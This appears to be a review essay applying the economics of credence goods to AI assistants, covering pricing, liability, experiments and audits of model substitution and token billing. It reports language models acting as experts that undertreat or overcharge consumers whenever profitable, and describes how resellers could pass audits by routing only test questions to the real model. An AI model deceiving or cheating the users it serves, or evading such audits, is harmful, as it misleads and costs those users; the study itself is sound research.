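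In one stable, intermediate outcome, garages lie to a quarter of the customers with minor problems, so a customer who hears "major" on her first visit has a 20% chance of having heard a lie. If she did, a second garage would tell her the truth three times out of four and save her 2. Her expected saving is 0.30, exactly the cost of the visit, so she is indifferent about going. If about 57% of such customers do go, lying earns a garage no more than honesty does. Honesty must also be profitable, and here honest garages earn a markup of 2 on minor repairs. Wolinsky, in *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, likewise finds that a markup on the less expensive services survives intense competition.

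In Liu and Moriya's model, experts differ in how well they suit a customer, as doctors differ in bedside manner. Customers who shop around for a better fit sometimes discover a lie by accident. If searching is easy and lying isn't too profitable, this keeps every expert honest. A platform that matches customers with suitable experts can increase cheating, because satisfied customers stop looking.

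*Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies customers who can verify the treatment but have to visit an expert to learn the price. When cheating is uncommon, a small fall in search costs can increase cheating and raise prices, because it mostly intensifies competition among the honest offers. Once search costs are low enough, all experts behave honestly.

Customers' freedom to refuse treatment can also weaken a seller's incentive to charge equal markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that this freedom does no harm when treatment is verifiable, because sellers can price close to cost. Their argument is convincing for competing sellers, but a single seller has no reason to price so low. In the example, a customer who hears that she needs the expensive treatment would pay 10 for something worth 10, and would rather leave if she could still have her 1.6.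 To keep her, the garage has to lower its prices to 4 and 8, which halves its profit to 2. It could earn the same 2 by charging 8 and giving everyone the expensive treatment. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews later work in which this freedom leads to overtreatment or undertreatment in some markets.

### Customers who differ

A single seller can also profit from differences among customers. Again ignoring outside options, suppose half the customers have a 20% chance of a major problem and the other half an 80% chance. Customers know their own risk, but the garage can't tell the two groups apart. If it offers everybody one honest price list, high-risk customers will accept a markup of at most 4.8.

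The garage can earn more by making two offers. The first is honest treatment at a markup of 7.2, which costs a low-risk customer 10 on average, the most she would pay. The second is the expensive treatment for 10, without a proper diagnosis. High-risk customers choose the second offer because honest treatment would cost them 12.4 on average. The garage now earns 5.6 per customer on average, and one in five high-risk customers gets the expensive treatment for a minor problem.

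Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that probably no industry works exactly like this, but they see a resemblance in computer retail, where some buyers pay a specialist dealer for advice and others pick a machine from a warehouse store. If customers differ in how much they value a repair rather than in their risk, sellers undertreat instead. Competition removes both problems by taking away the seller's power over prices.

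Customers may also differ in what they know. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss a model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which some customers get an early hint about their problem and the seller can see it. Among customers who care a lot about a repair, those with a bad hint are the most likely to be cheated, because they are more willing to believe that the problem is major.

### Customers who check

In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, the AI system didn't react to the employee's decision about whether to check its work, but a seller does react to a customer's decision. In *Trust, but Verify*, Kim (2025) studies a single seller who is liable for fixing the problem and a customer who can pay to investigate the seller's recommendation before accepting it. The customer chooses how thorough the investigation is, and a more thorough one costs more.

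In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are major. Fixing a major problem is worth 5 to the customer and costs the seller 4, while fixing a minor one is worth 3 and costs 1. If checking is prohibitively expensive, the seller charges 5 for a major repair and 3 for a minor one. The customer keeps the seller honest by refusing half of all "major" recommendations at random. Calling a minor problem major then earns the seller 4 half the time, an average of 2, which is the same as the sure profit from telling the truth. But half of the major problems go unfixed, and the customer gains nothing because each price equals what the repair is worth to her.

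If checking is free, lies never succeed and every problem gets fixed. The customer still gains nothing, since the seller can charge the full 3 and 5 and be believed.

Between these extremes, both sides do better than they would if checking were impossible. At a price of 5, the customer has nothing to gain from an honest recommendation, so she won't pay to check it. The seller has to cut the price to make checking worthwhile, and the customer keeps part of the saving. With a moderate checking cost, the best price for a major repair is about 4.83. The seller also has to cheat occasionally, because a customer who was sure of the seller's honesty would stop checking.

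Kim concludes that AI tools that offer a cheap second opinion can benefit both customers and experts, but that making checks completely free would take away customers' bargaining power. The second conclusion seems less robust than the first, because the customer's gain in the example is only a few hundredths out of a possible total of 1.75 and depends on there being only one seller. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition gives customers the whole surplus without such bargaining.

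### Where AI assistants depart from the model

Equal markups reassure only customers who know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call "a very strong assumption" in a footnote. Suppose the garage posts prices of 6 and 10 but finds a supplier who lowers the cost of the expensive treatment from 6 to 5.5. Its markups are now 4 and 4.5, and it overtreats everyone. If the cost instead rises to 6.5, it undertreats everyone. The customer sees the same two prices in each case. The translator with the tax assistant is in a worse position than this customer, because she doesn't know which model the operator uses or what the operator pays for it.

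*Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) examines an expert whose cost of fixing a major problem may be high or low. Under liability alone, some major problems remain unsolved. When the treatment is also verifiable, some customers with minor problems get the expensive treatment. Proof of which model answered the translator's questions might therefore replace one problem with another.

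Her flat price of $15 a month looks like the honest price under liability. But without liability, a garage that charges a flat 8 earns 6 on a cheap treatment and only 2 on an expensive one. The closest precedent may be the American health maintenance organization, which provides medical care to its members for a fixed fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer present it as an example of efficient flat pricing, but acknowledge complaints that such organizations withhold expensive treatments that patients need. They add that these organizations have sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability.

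Liability also depends on someone noticing the failure. Since people rarely notice a missed deduction, the translator may be satisfied in all four cases of the table. Even when someone notices a failure, its cause may be unclear. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a repaired car can break down later for unrelated reasons, and that a court can't easily establish whether a patient is still in pain.

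Users can leave an assistant far more easily than a driver can leave a garage with the engine in pieces, so the commitment assumption fails too. This lets them seek second opinions, but in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model these don't replace liability, because honest specialists exist only where liability already prevents undertreatment. Without liability, a garage can call a major problem minor, supply the cheap treatment and keep the customer's money.

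Sellers are tempted to undertreat because c_H is higher than c_L, so the temptation disappears if both treatments cost them the same. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by Winand Emons in which an expert pays in advance for enough capacity to treat everyone properly. Customers who can see that capacity trust the expert, who would save nothing by doing less. Likewise, an AI operator that had prepaid for a strong model and had no other use for the capacity would save nothing by switching to a weaker one. But its users would have to know about the arrangement. In Emons's model, the market breaks down when customers can see neither the capacity nor the treatment.

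Finally, the garage in the model earns money only from its customers. If a parts maker also paid it 1 for every expensive treatment, then at prices of 6 and 10 it would earn 4 on the cheap treatment and 5 on the expensive one, and it would overtreat everyone. One remedy, which Darby and Karni discussed in 1973, is to separate diagnosis from treatment. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, an expert who doesn't sell the treatment has no reason to recommend the wrong one, unless the expert colludes with the seller. An assistant that only gives advice seems to meet this condition, but a referral fee from an accounting firm would undo the separation without changing the $15 that the translator pays.

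## Experiments with human and AI experts

The standard model predicts that either liability or verifiability alone is enough to get every customer the treatment she needs. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students and found that it held for liability but not for verifiability.

### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

The students played in groups of eight, four as sellers and four as consumers, for 16 rounds. As in the garage example, the two treatments cost 2 and 6, a solved problem was worth 10, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6. Each group played one of 16 versions of the market, which differed in whether there was liability, whether there was verifiability, whether consumers could choose among sellers, and whether they could recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Where liability or verifiability applied, sellers didn't have the option it forbade.

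The table covers the eight versions in which consumers couldn't recognize sellers. Efficiency is 0% if everyone stays out of the market and 100% if every consumer gets the right treatment.

| Rule | Consumers who trade (one assigned seller) | Efficiency (one assigned seller) | Consumers who trade (choice of four) | Efficiency (choice of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 73% | 13% |
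| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 88% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | 98% | 88% |

With one assigned seller, verifiability should have raised efficiency to 100%, but efficiency was only 16%, no better than with no rule. Sellers gave the cheap treatment to 60% of the consumers who had a major problem, and consumers earned 1.06 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

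Prices explain part of the failure, because only about 4% of the price lists had equal markups. The most common list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an honest seller and the consumer would each gain 4 from a minor repair and 2 from a major one, which looks fair. But once the consumer has accepted, a seller who finds a major problem earns 4 by supplying the cheap treatment and only 2 by supplying the expensive one that would solve it.

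Equal markups didn't make sellers reliably honest either, although the standard model assumes that sellers won't cheat when they gain nothing from it. With equal markups, sellers overtreated 40% of the consumers who had a minor problem, compared with 5% across all price lists. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that many sellers care about how the gains are divided. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A consumer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one, so a seller who resents earning less than the customer can make their gains equal, at no cost, by overtreating.

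The effect of liability depends less on sellers' motives. Overtreating only wastes the seller's own money, so both greedy and envious sellers avoid it, and overtreatment fell to 2%. Sellers overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could, and consumers paid 7.77 on average, compared with 6.44 under verifiability. Consumers were still better off, earning 2.12 on average.

Verifiability did better when consumers could choose among four sellers, raising efficiency from 13% to 34%, and from 14% to 46% when consumers could also recognize the sellers. It may therefore be of some use in a competitive market like the one for AI assistants, but even 46% is only about half the efficiency achieved with liability.

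Letting consumers identify sellers helped less than one might expect. When consumers were each assigned a seller and there were no rules, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that consumers became too trusting. They knew only how a seller had treated them, not other consumers, and a consumer with a minor problem can't tell that the seller would have undertreated a major one.

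Laboratory tests of other remedies have also had disappointing results. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which medical students tended to give too much treatment when paid for each service and too little when paid a fixed fee per patient. The translator's $15 subscription is also a fixed fee. The same review describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which one person made the diagnosis and another provided the treatment. Separating the roles reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the 5% gain in efficiency was not statistically significant.

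### Taxis, computers, teeth and cars

To measure cheating outside the laboratory, researchers have to know what the customer really needed, so they usually send undercover customers with a known problem or no problem.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with taxi rides in Athens. In a taxi ride, a detour is overtreatment and a manipulated bill is overcharging. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. Passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Passengers' apparent income made no difference.

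The drivers apparently chose how to cheat based on what the passenger couldn't check. An AI assistant receives much more information about what its customers can't check than a taxi driver does, because users explain in writing what they don't understand. An operator could use this information to cheat selectively.

Overcharging also depends on who pays. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some Athens taxi passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers overcharged 37% of these passengers, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers use "second-degree moral hazard" to mean a seller's response to a customer who has little reason to watch the cost.

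*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) found an even larger effect in computer repair. Undercover customers took computers with the same defect, a faulty memory module, to 61 Austrian shops, and half of the customers said they had insurance, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than €125 with it, an increase of over 80%. Most of the increase came from shops replacing working parts and overstating their hours.

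Insurance had mixed effects in a laboratory market too. In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) studied experts who could be unsure what the customer needed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that insured consumers entered the market more often, but that experts mistreated them more often and invested less in accurate diagnosis.

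Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also report figures for dentists and garages. In Switzerland, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28%) recommended some. The rate was higher when the patient appeared to have low social status. When the economist Henry Schneider visited garages undercover, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. According to Dulleck and colleagues, Schneider also found that some mechanics neglected urgent defects and some billed for parts or labor they had not supplied.

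These rates probably include some honest mistakes. A dentist may sincerely see decay where a colleague sees none, and a mechanic may replace a part as a precaution. But honest mistakes don't explain the effect of insurance well, since every shop was given the same fault to repair. The insurance experiment is therefore better evidence of deliberate cheating than the figures for dentists and garages, although it covered only about 30 shops in each group.

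Overtreatment was far more common in these field studies than in the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues offer several reasons for this in medicine: insurers often pay the bill, doctors usually don't set their own prices, and a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and afraid of a lawsuit has reason to do more. The choice of participants may matter too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer mention a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants. These factors don't make overtreatment likely in a tax assistant with a flat subscription.

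Customers can protect themselves to some extent. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a 2023 field experiment on repair prices by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, in which online ratings improved outcomes but giving customers the chance to diagnose the fault themselves didn't. One plausible reason is that bad ratings can drive away new customers, whereas the students in the laboratory could remember only their own experience.

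### AI experts and AI customers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, the economist Alexander Erlei kept the costs and values of the student experiment but replaced some or all of the people with a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four experts competed for four consumers in a single round. Theory predicts some trade even without rules, because experts who attracted nobody earned nothing. It predicts that experts will charge 3 and always supply the cheap treatment, and that consumers will accept because they still gain 2 on average.

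The model played all eight roles in 480 simulated markets. The experts received either no objective or an instruction to maximize their own profit, care only about fairness, or maximize the two sides' total profit. No AI consumer approached an AI expert without liability, whatever the expert's objective, but all of them did with liability.

The AI consumers were often right to stay out of the market. Experts with no stated objective cheated much as the openly selfish ones did, and most prices were too high to be worth the risk. But consumers, who couldn't see an expert's objective, also avoided the experts told to maximize total profit, who treated consumers honestly in both kinds of market without liability. When treatment was verifiable, these experts posted the equal-markup prices of 4 and 8, and their honesty would have left consumers with 4 on average. The consumers acted as if they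 expected always to get the cheap treatment, which would have left them with only 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, March 2026) ran similar markets with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found less clear-cut results. In single-round markets without rules, AI consumers approached only the experts who were maximizing total profit. Those experts charged 2 and 6, and lost money on average. With verifiability, many consumers also approached experts with no stated objective who charged 4 and 7. At those prices experts earn more from the cheap treatment, and these experts did intend to undertreat.

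No consumers approached the selfish experts, who charged 5 and 9. Those prices have equal markups, which should have reassured a consumer who knew the theory. The GPT-5.1 consumers apparently went by how low the prices were and ignored what the markups implied about the expert's incentives. They were lucky, because the selfish experts planned to cheat despite the equal markups.

Erlei and Meub also let the same eight AI players trade for 16 rounds, which answers the objection that a single round gives experts no reason to protect their reputation. Competition pushed prices down, and in the markets with selfish experts and no rules, nearly all consumers traded from the fourth round on. But the experts kept planning to undertreat almost everyone with a major problem.

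Consumers did worse when they could recognize these experts. The four consumers in a market earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when experts were anonymous. They would have earned $102 if all four had stayed out. When experts had no stated objective, consumers did better with recognizable experts, earning $184 compared with $103 with anonymous ones. Each figure is an average of only 15 simulated markets with a single model, so neither result is a good basis for predicting how reputation will work among AI agents.

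AI markets were also more uniform than human ones. In the comparable student market without rules, sellers undertreated 73% of the consumers with a major problem. GPT-5.1 undertreated nearly all of them when it had a selfish objective or none stated, and hardly any when its instructions mentioned fairness or total profit. Copies of one model with the same instructions mostly make the same choice, whereas a group of hundreds of students includes both honest people and cheats. One sentence from an operator could therefore determine how an assistant treats all its users.

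It is uncertain how much such a sentence would matter in a real assistant. The instructions described a game between "Player A" and "Player B", avoided morally loaded words and told the model to find a strategy. A model might well treat a user with a tax question better than it treats Player B. The exact percentages are also unlikely to hold for newer models, because the two tested, from October 2024 and November 2025, are no longer current and already differed from each other in the prices they set and the offers they accepted. The finding that a model's honesty depends on its instructions looks more robust, since it appeared in both models.

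### Human customers and AI experts

People trusted AI experts less than human ones, but mainly when no rules protected them. In Erlei's single-round markets without rules, 66% of consumers approached human experts, while between 44% and 50% approached experts played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had been instructed to maximize its side's profit. With liability, about 78% of consumers approached an expert, whether human or AI.

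Their caution was justified. Only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat any consumer, even though they would never meet the consumers again, while the AI experts cheated whenever it was profitable. Erlei had told the model that its choices would affect real people's earnings, so mistaking the consumers for simulations can't fully explain its cheating.

Erlei measures efficiency as a share of the highest possible income, so a market with no trade still scores about 27%. Without rules, markets with human experts reached 61% and those with AI experts 37% or 38%. Liability raised both to about 84%, but it didn't protect consumers from high prices. Under liability, AI experts earned 12.4 per group and their consumers 7.6, whereas human experts had earned 5.2 and their consumers 10.1.

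One version shows how a signal that works for human sellers can mislead customers of an AI. Erlei gave the model 300 records of consumers' choices and experts' prices from human markets. When treatment was verifiable, the model copied a common human price list, 4 and 8. Consumers evidently took the equal markups as a good sign, and 67% of them approached, as many as approached human experts. The model gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. The four consumers in a group earned 4.8 in total, but would have earned 6.4 by staying out.

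### Disclosing the assistant's objective

If an assistant's conduct depends on its instructions, an operator could try to win trust by disclosing them. Erlei's last experiment tested this by letting human experts hand their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every expert played some markets in which the model could only maximize the expert's profit, and others in which the expert could choose the model's objective. Most experts handed over their decisions, and more did so when they could choose the objective. Of those who chose one, a small majority picked an objective that took the consumer's earnings into account.

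Then 610 consumers saw the prices and learned which experts had delegated. Some also learned the AI's objective. The table gives the results for the conditions without liability or verifiability.

| AI's objective | Consumers learn it? | Consumers who approach an expert | Efficiency | Average earnings per consumer | Average earnings per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
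| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's profit | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's profit | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Letting experts choose a less selfish objective barely improved efficiency unless consumers could see the objective. Selfish AI experts charged 3 and 5, while those with other objectives charged 4 and 8. When the objectives were hidden, 53% of consumers chose a selfish AI, probably because of its lower prices, and only 20% chose one that maximized total profit. Disclosing the objectives changed these shares to 11% and 58%. Human experts who had made the decisions themselves also lost customers.

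The consumers had good reason to switch. On average, a consumer gains nothing from a selfish AI that always supplies the cheap treatment and charges 5. The consumer gains 4 from an honest AI that charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and still gains 2 from an AI that solves every problem but always charges 8.

Disclosure also raised efficiency when treatment was verifiable, from 52% to 72%. Under liability it made no statistically significant difference, presumably because consumers already knew that the expert would solve their problem. Disclosure is therefore most useful where customers can't rely on liability. The translator, for example, can't rely on it if she never notices a missed deduction.

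However, operators may not want to disclose their AI's objective. Without rules, experts earned the most, 1.9 on average, when their AI was selfish and consumers didn't know it. When treatment was verifiable, they did best with an objective they had chosen and consumers could see. The experts didn't know that consumers might learn their choice. If they had known, more of them might have picked an objective that consumers would like, but this would help consumers only if the AI followed it.

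Even a true statement of an AI expert's objective can mislead consumers. In the simulations between AI players, experts told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the consumers with major problems when treatment was verifiable. Under liability, experts told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time. This was consistent with their instructions, because overcharging moves money from the consumer to the expert without changing the total, but a consumer who read the objective as a promise of fair prices would have been wrong.

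The experiment differs most from a real market in that Erlei guaranteed every disclosure to be true. A real operator can publish one system prompt and run another. Erlei expects that, without regulation, consumers would mostly dismiss such disclosures as cheap talk, because selfish experts would make them too.

The experiment's numbers allow a rough estimate of how many false statements would make disclosure worthless. Suppose selfish operators copy both the statement and the prices of the honest ones. An honest assistant that charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one leaves the consumer with an average gain of 4. A selfish one with the same prices supplies the cheap treatment, charges 8 and solves the problem half the time, so the consumer loses 3 on average. If slightly more than a third of the statements are false, the average gain falls below the 1.6 that consumers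 get by staying out of the market. In Erlei's experiment, just under half of the experts who chose an objective for their AI chose their own profit. If they had all been able to lie, consumers would have done better to ignore the statements and stay out.

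## Proving which model ran and how much work it did

A garage can prove it replaced an engine by handing over the old one, but the user of an AI service receives only text and can rarely tell from it which model wrote it or how much computing it took. In the standard model of credence goods, such a service isn't verifiable. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to make it verifiable, which differ widely in the resources they need and in what they prove.

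### A cheaper model under a better name

A seller that supplies a cheap model under a better one's name overcharges all its customers and undertreats those whose tasks needed the better model.

The best evidence of this comes from resellers. Software calls a model through an application programming interface, or API. Some countries, including China and Russia, have no direct access to OpenAI's API, and official prices can be too high for students. Resellers pass these users' requests through their own accounts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services, which they call "shadow APIs", by searching the code that researchers publish with their papers.

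Even academic researchers used these services. The 17 services appeared in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Yet 15 of the 17 had operators whose identities were not transparent, and four had closed by the time the audit was published.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025. They checked eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model offered by one service). Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers match most closely. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

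One service charged 9% more than OpenAI's own price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it answered 42.9% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored only 3.3%, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 14.4%. If the match is correct, customers with science questions mainly overpaid, while those with hard mathematics problems also got worse answers.

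The largest fall in quality had a different cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, when the researchers reached it through Google, but about 37% through the three resellers. The fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time, so a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, though wrong settings or shortened inputs could also explain the drop.

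### What a fingerprint leaves open

A mismatch doesn't prove that the seller cheated. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money has no obvious reason to make that substitution. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a far weaker model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. Those scores make the match hard to believe, although the endpoints evidently differed from the official service in some way.

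The program's error rate is also in dispute. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported in *KBF* that it flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail, compared with the 11 that did. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival test, so they had some reason to look for faults. Still, 45.83% is safer to read as the share of endpoints whose results needed explaining than as the share that cheated, and it doesn't cover the 14 services that nobody tested in depth.

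The rival test uses questions about obscure numerical facts that a model answers the same way every time, including some it reliably gets wrong. Other models seldom make the same mistakes. In trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 commercially plausible substitutions, with no false alarms. Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude models. The platforms and models differed from those in the earlier audit, so the lower rate doesn't show that resellers have improved.

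A seller's own discount tier may be a better warning sign than a low price relative to other sellers. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints, though that sample is too small to rule one out. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers on the same platforms. For Claude Opus 4.6, they flagged the cheap tier on five of seven platforms and the expensive tier on one.

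These tests cost very little. Fang and colleagues put the cost of one audit at $0.67 or less, after a one-time cost for preparing the questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cut it to $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models they priced. They ask an endpoint 250 times to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Some websites already offer automated checks of resellers.

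The bigger difficulty for third-party assistants is that such tests compare behavior, so they can't distinguish a different model from the same model with a hidden prompt or added tools, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. Every operator writes a system prompt, so an honest assistant may well behave differently from the bare model. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that such prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, and proposes comparing which tools a model chooses instead. The translator doesn't even have a claim to test, because the company that sells her tax assistant never said which model it uses. The company can test its own supplier, since it knows which model it ordered.

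A dishonest seller can also pass a test by recognizing the test questions and sending only those to the real model, or by using the cheap model for only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls the second case the hard and economically relevant one. At the prices used earlier, moving 10% of a million questions from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 would save $2,000. Fang and colleagues' test caught 95% of such sellers only once the substitute answered between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

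Quantization, which means rounding the numbers inside a model so that it needs less memory and costs less to run, is even harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish text written by rounded models from text written by the originals, and the programs did no better than chance. The rounded models also scored nearly the same as the originals on standard tests. A customer might reasonably not care about a difference this small, but Cai and colleagues worry that rounding could affect a model's safety or introduce biases, which tests of general ability might not detect.

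### Bills for tokens that customers can't count

A provider that runs the right model can still overcharge by overstating how many tokens the model produced, because only the provider observes that number. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* explains why the customer can't work it out from the text. A model's vocabulary contains long pieces of words, short pieces and single characters, so the same text can be divided into tokens in many ways. For example, a model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model produced "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens, and the customer would see the same text.

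Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest one offers the same model for $8 but reports 25% more tokens than it used. Both collect the same amount per answer, but the dishonest provider appears 20% cheaper. The paper shows that providers have the opportunity and incentive to overreport, but it doesn't document any provider doing so.

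Its remedy is to charge by the character. The argument assumes that the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens. If two ways of dividing the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Removing that incentive requires every division to have the same price. One possible division is into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could switch to $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same.

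If a provider charged by the character, its costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In a trial with a small Llama model and an average margin of 20%, the provider would have made a profit on about 92% of answers and a loss on the rest. The losses tended to come from answers in languages other than English, which have fewer characters per token. Charging by the character also doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier.

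Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it but show customers at most a summary. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured 25 to 46 tokens of hidden reasoning for every token of answer in four OpenAI models of the time, so more than 90% of the tokens billed were hidden from the customer.

Sun and colleagues see a similar risk in services that split a task among several AI agents, each of which calls models and tools. A provider could overcharge by billing for calls that never took place, or overtreat by making real calls that the task didn't need. An exact record of the calls would expose only the overcharging.

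With the tax assistant, the tax company is the more likely victim because it pays for the tokens. It could hire an auditor to check its supplier's counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) introduces an audit that compares the reported counts with the number of tokens the model would normally use for the same text. The audit detected misreporting within about 70 answers and had less than a 5% chance of flagging an honest provider.

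The auditor needs to know how likely the model was to choose each token. Anyone can calculate that for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, but for a closed model the provider would have to cooperate. More generally, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest providers can defeat audits that rely on their own records, so the evidence has to come from a source they don't control.

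### Pricing plans as price menus

Even with perfect counts, a seller can choose how much work to do. We can assess AI pricing plans, like the garage's price lists, by checking whether the markup is equal on every service. This approach is inferred from the standard model and has not been tested.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question with short work that costs 1 cent or long work that costs 5 cents, and half of all questions need the long work. The table compares three plans, with amounts in cents.

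| Plan | Price (short, long) | Profit (short, long) | What earns the operator most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 100% | 2 and 10 | 1 and 5 | Long work on every question |
| Flat fee per question | 6 and 6 | 5 and 1 | Short work on every question |
| Cost plus 3 cents | 4 and 8 | 3 and 3 | Neither |

An honest operator would charge customers 6 cents on average under all three plans and earn 3 cents. A dishonest operator could raise its profit to 5 cents by doing long work for everyone under the first plan, or short work for everyone under the second.

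Token prices resemble the first plan when the seller sets them at a fixed percentage above cost. Longer answers, more reasoning and extra calls then bring in more profit. A lower markup reduces the incentive to do unnecessary work. At 10%, the operator would gain only 0.4 cents by doing long work on a question that didn't need it.

The translator's subscription is closer to the flat fee, except that the operator also gains if she asks fewer questions.

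Credits are harder to classify. According to Sun and colleagues, the AI agent company Manus charged $19 a month in 2025 for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. A task therefore used roughly 630 to 950 credits, worth about $6 to $10, and customers could rarely tell what a given task had cost. An operator that decides how many credits a task uses profits most by deducting many and doing little work.

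Another company on the list, Relevance AI, also charged $19 a month but let customers connect their own accounts with a model developer. A customer who does this pays the developer for the tokens and the operator for everything else. The operator then earns about the same no matter which model the customer uses or how long it works, much as it would under the third plan. The developer still profits from long answers, and the customer has to know enough to choose a model.

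### Re-running, attestation and cryptographic proof

Stronger evidence about what ran has to come from the computation itself. One approach is for a third party to repeat the computation and compare the results, which requires the model's weights, the complete input and the random numbers that guided the choice of words. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models have none of these. For the tax assistant, the complete input would include the operator's system prompt and the translator's invoices, which she might not want another company to see.

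Repeating a computation exactly is also hard. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to services offering two small open models and to their own copies of the models, with all randomness turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in chips and software. A checker therefore has to allow some difference or get every party to use software that removes it. In one such scheme, several providers run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement, which works as long as at least one provider is honest. Checking an answer this way requires at least one extra run, so a checker would probably test only a sample.

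Hardware attestation can show which model ran without running it a second time. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer's software compares that fingerprint with a published one. If they match, the customer knows which program and weights were running, provided the chip maker and the chip's security can be trusted.

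This protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. The protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, and 15% fewer when handling a single request.

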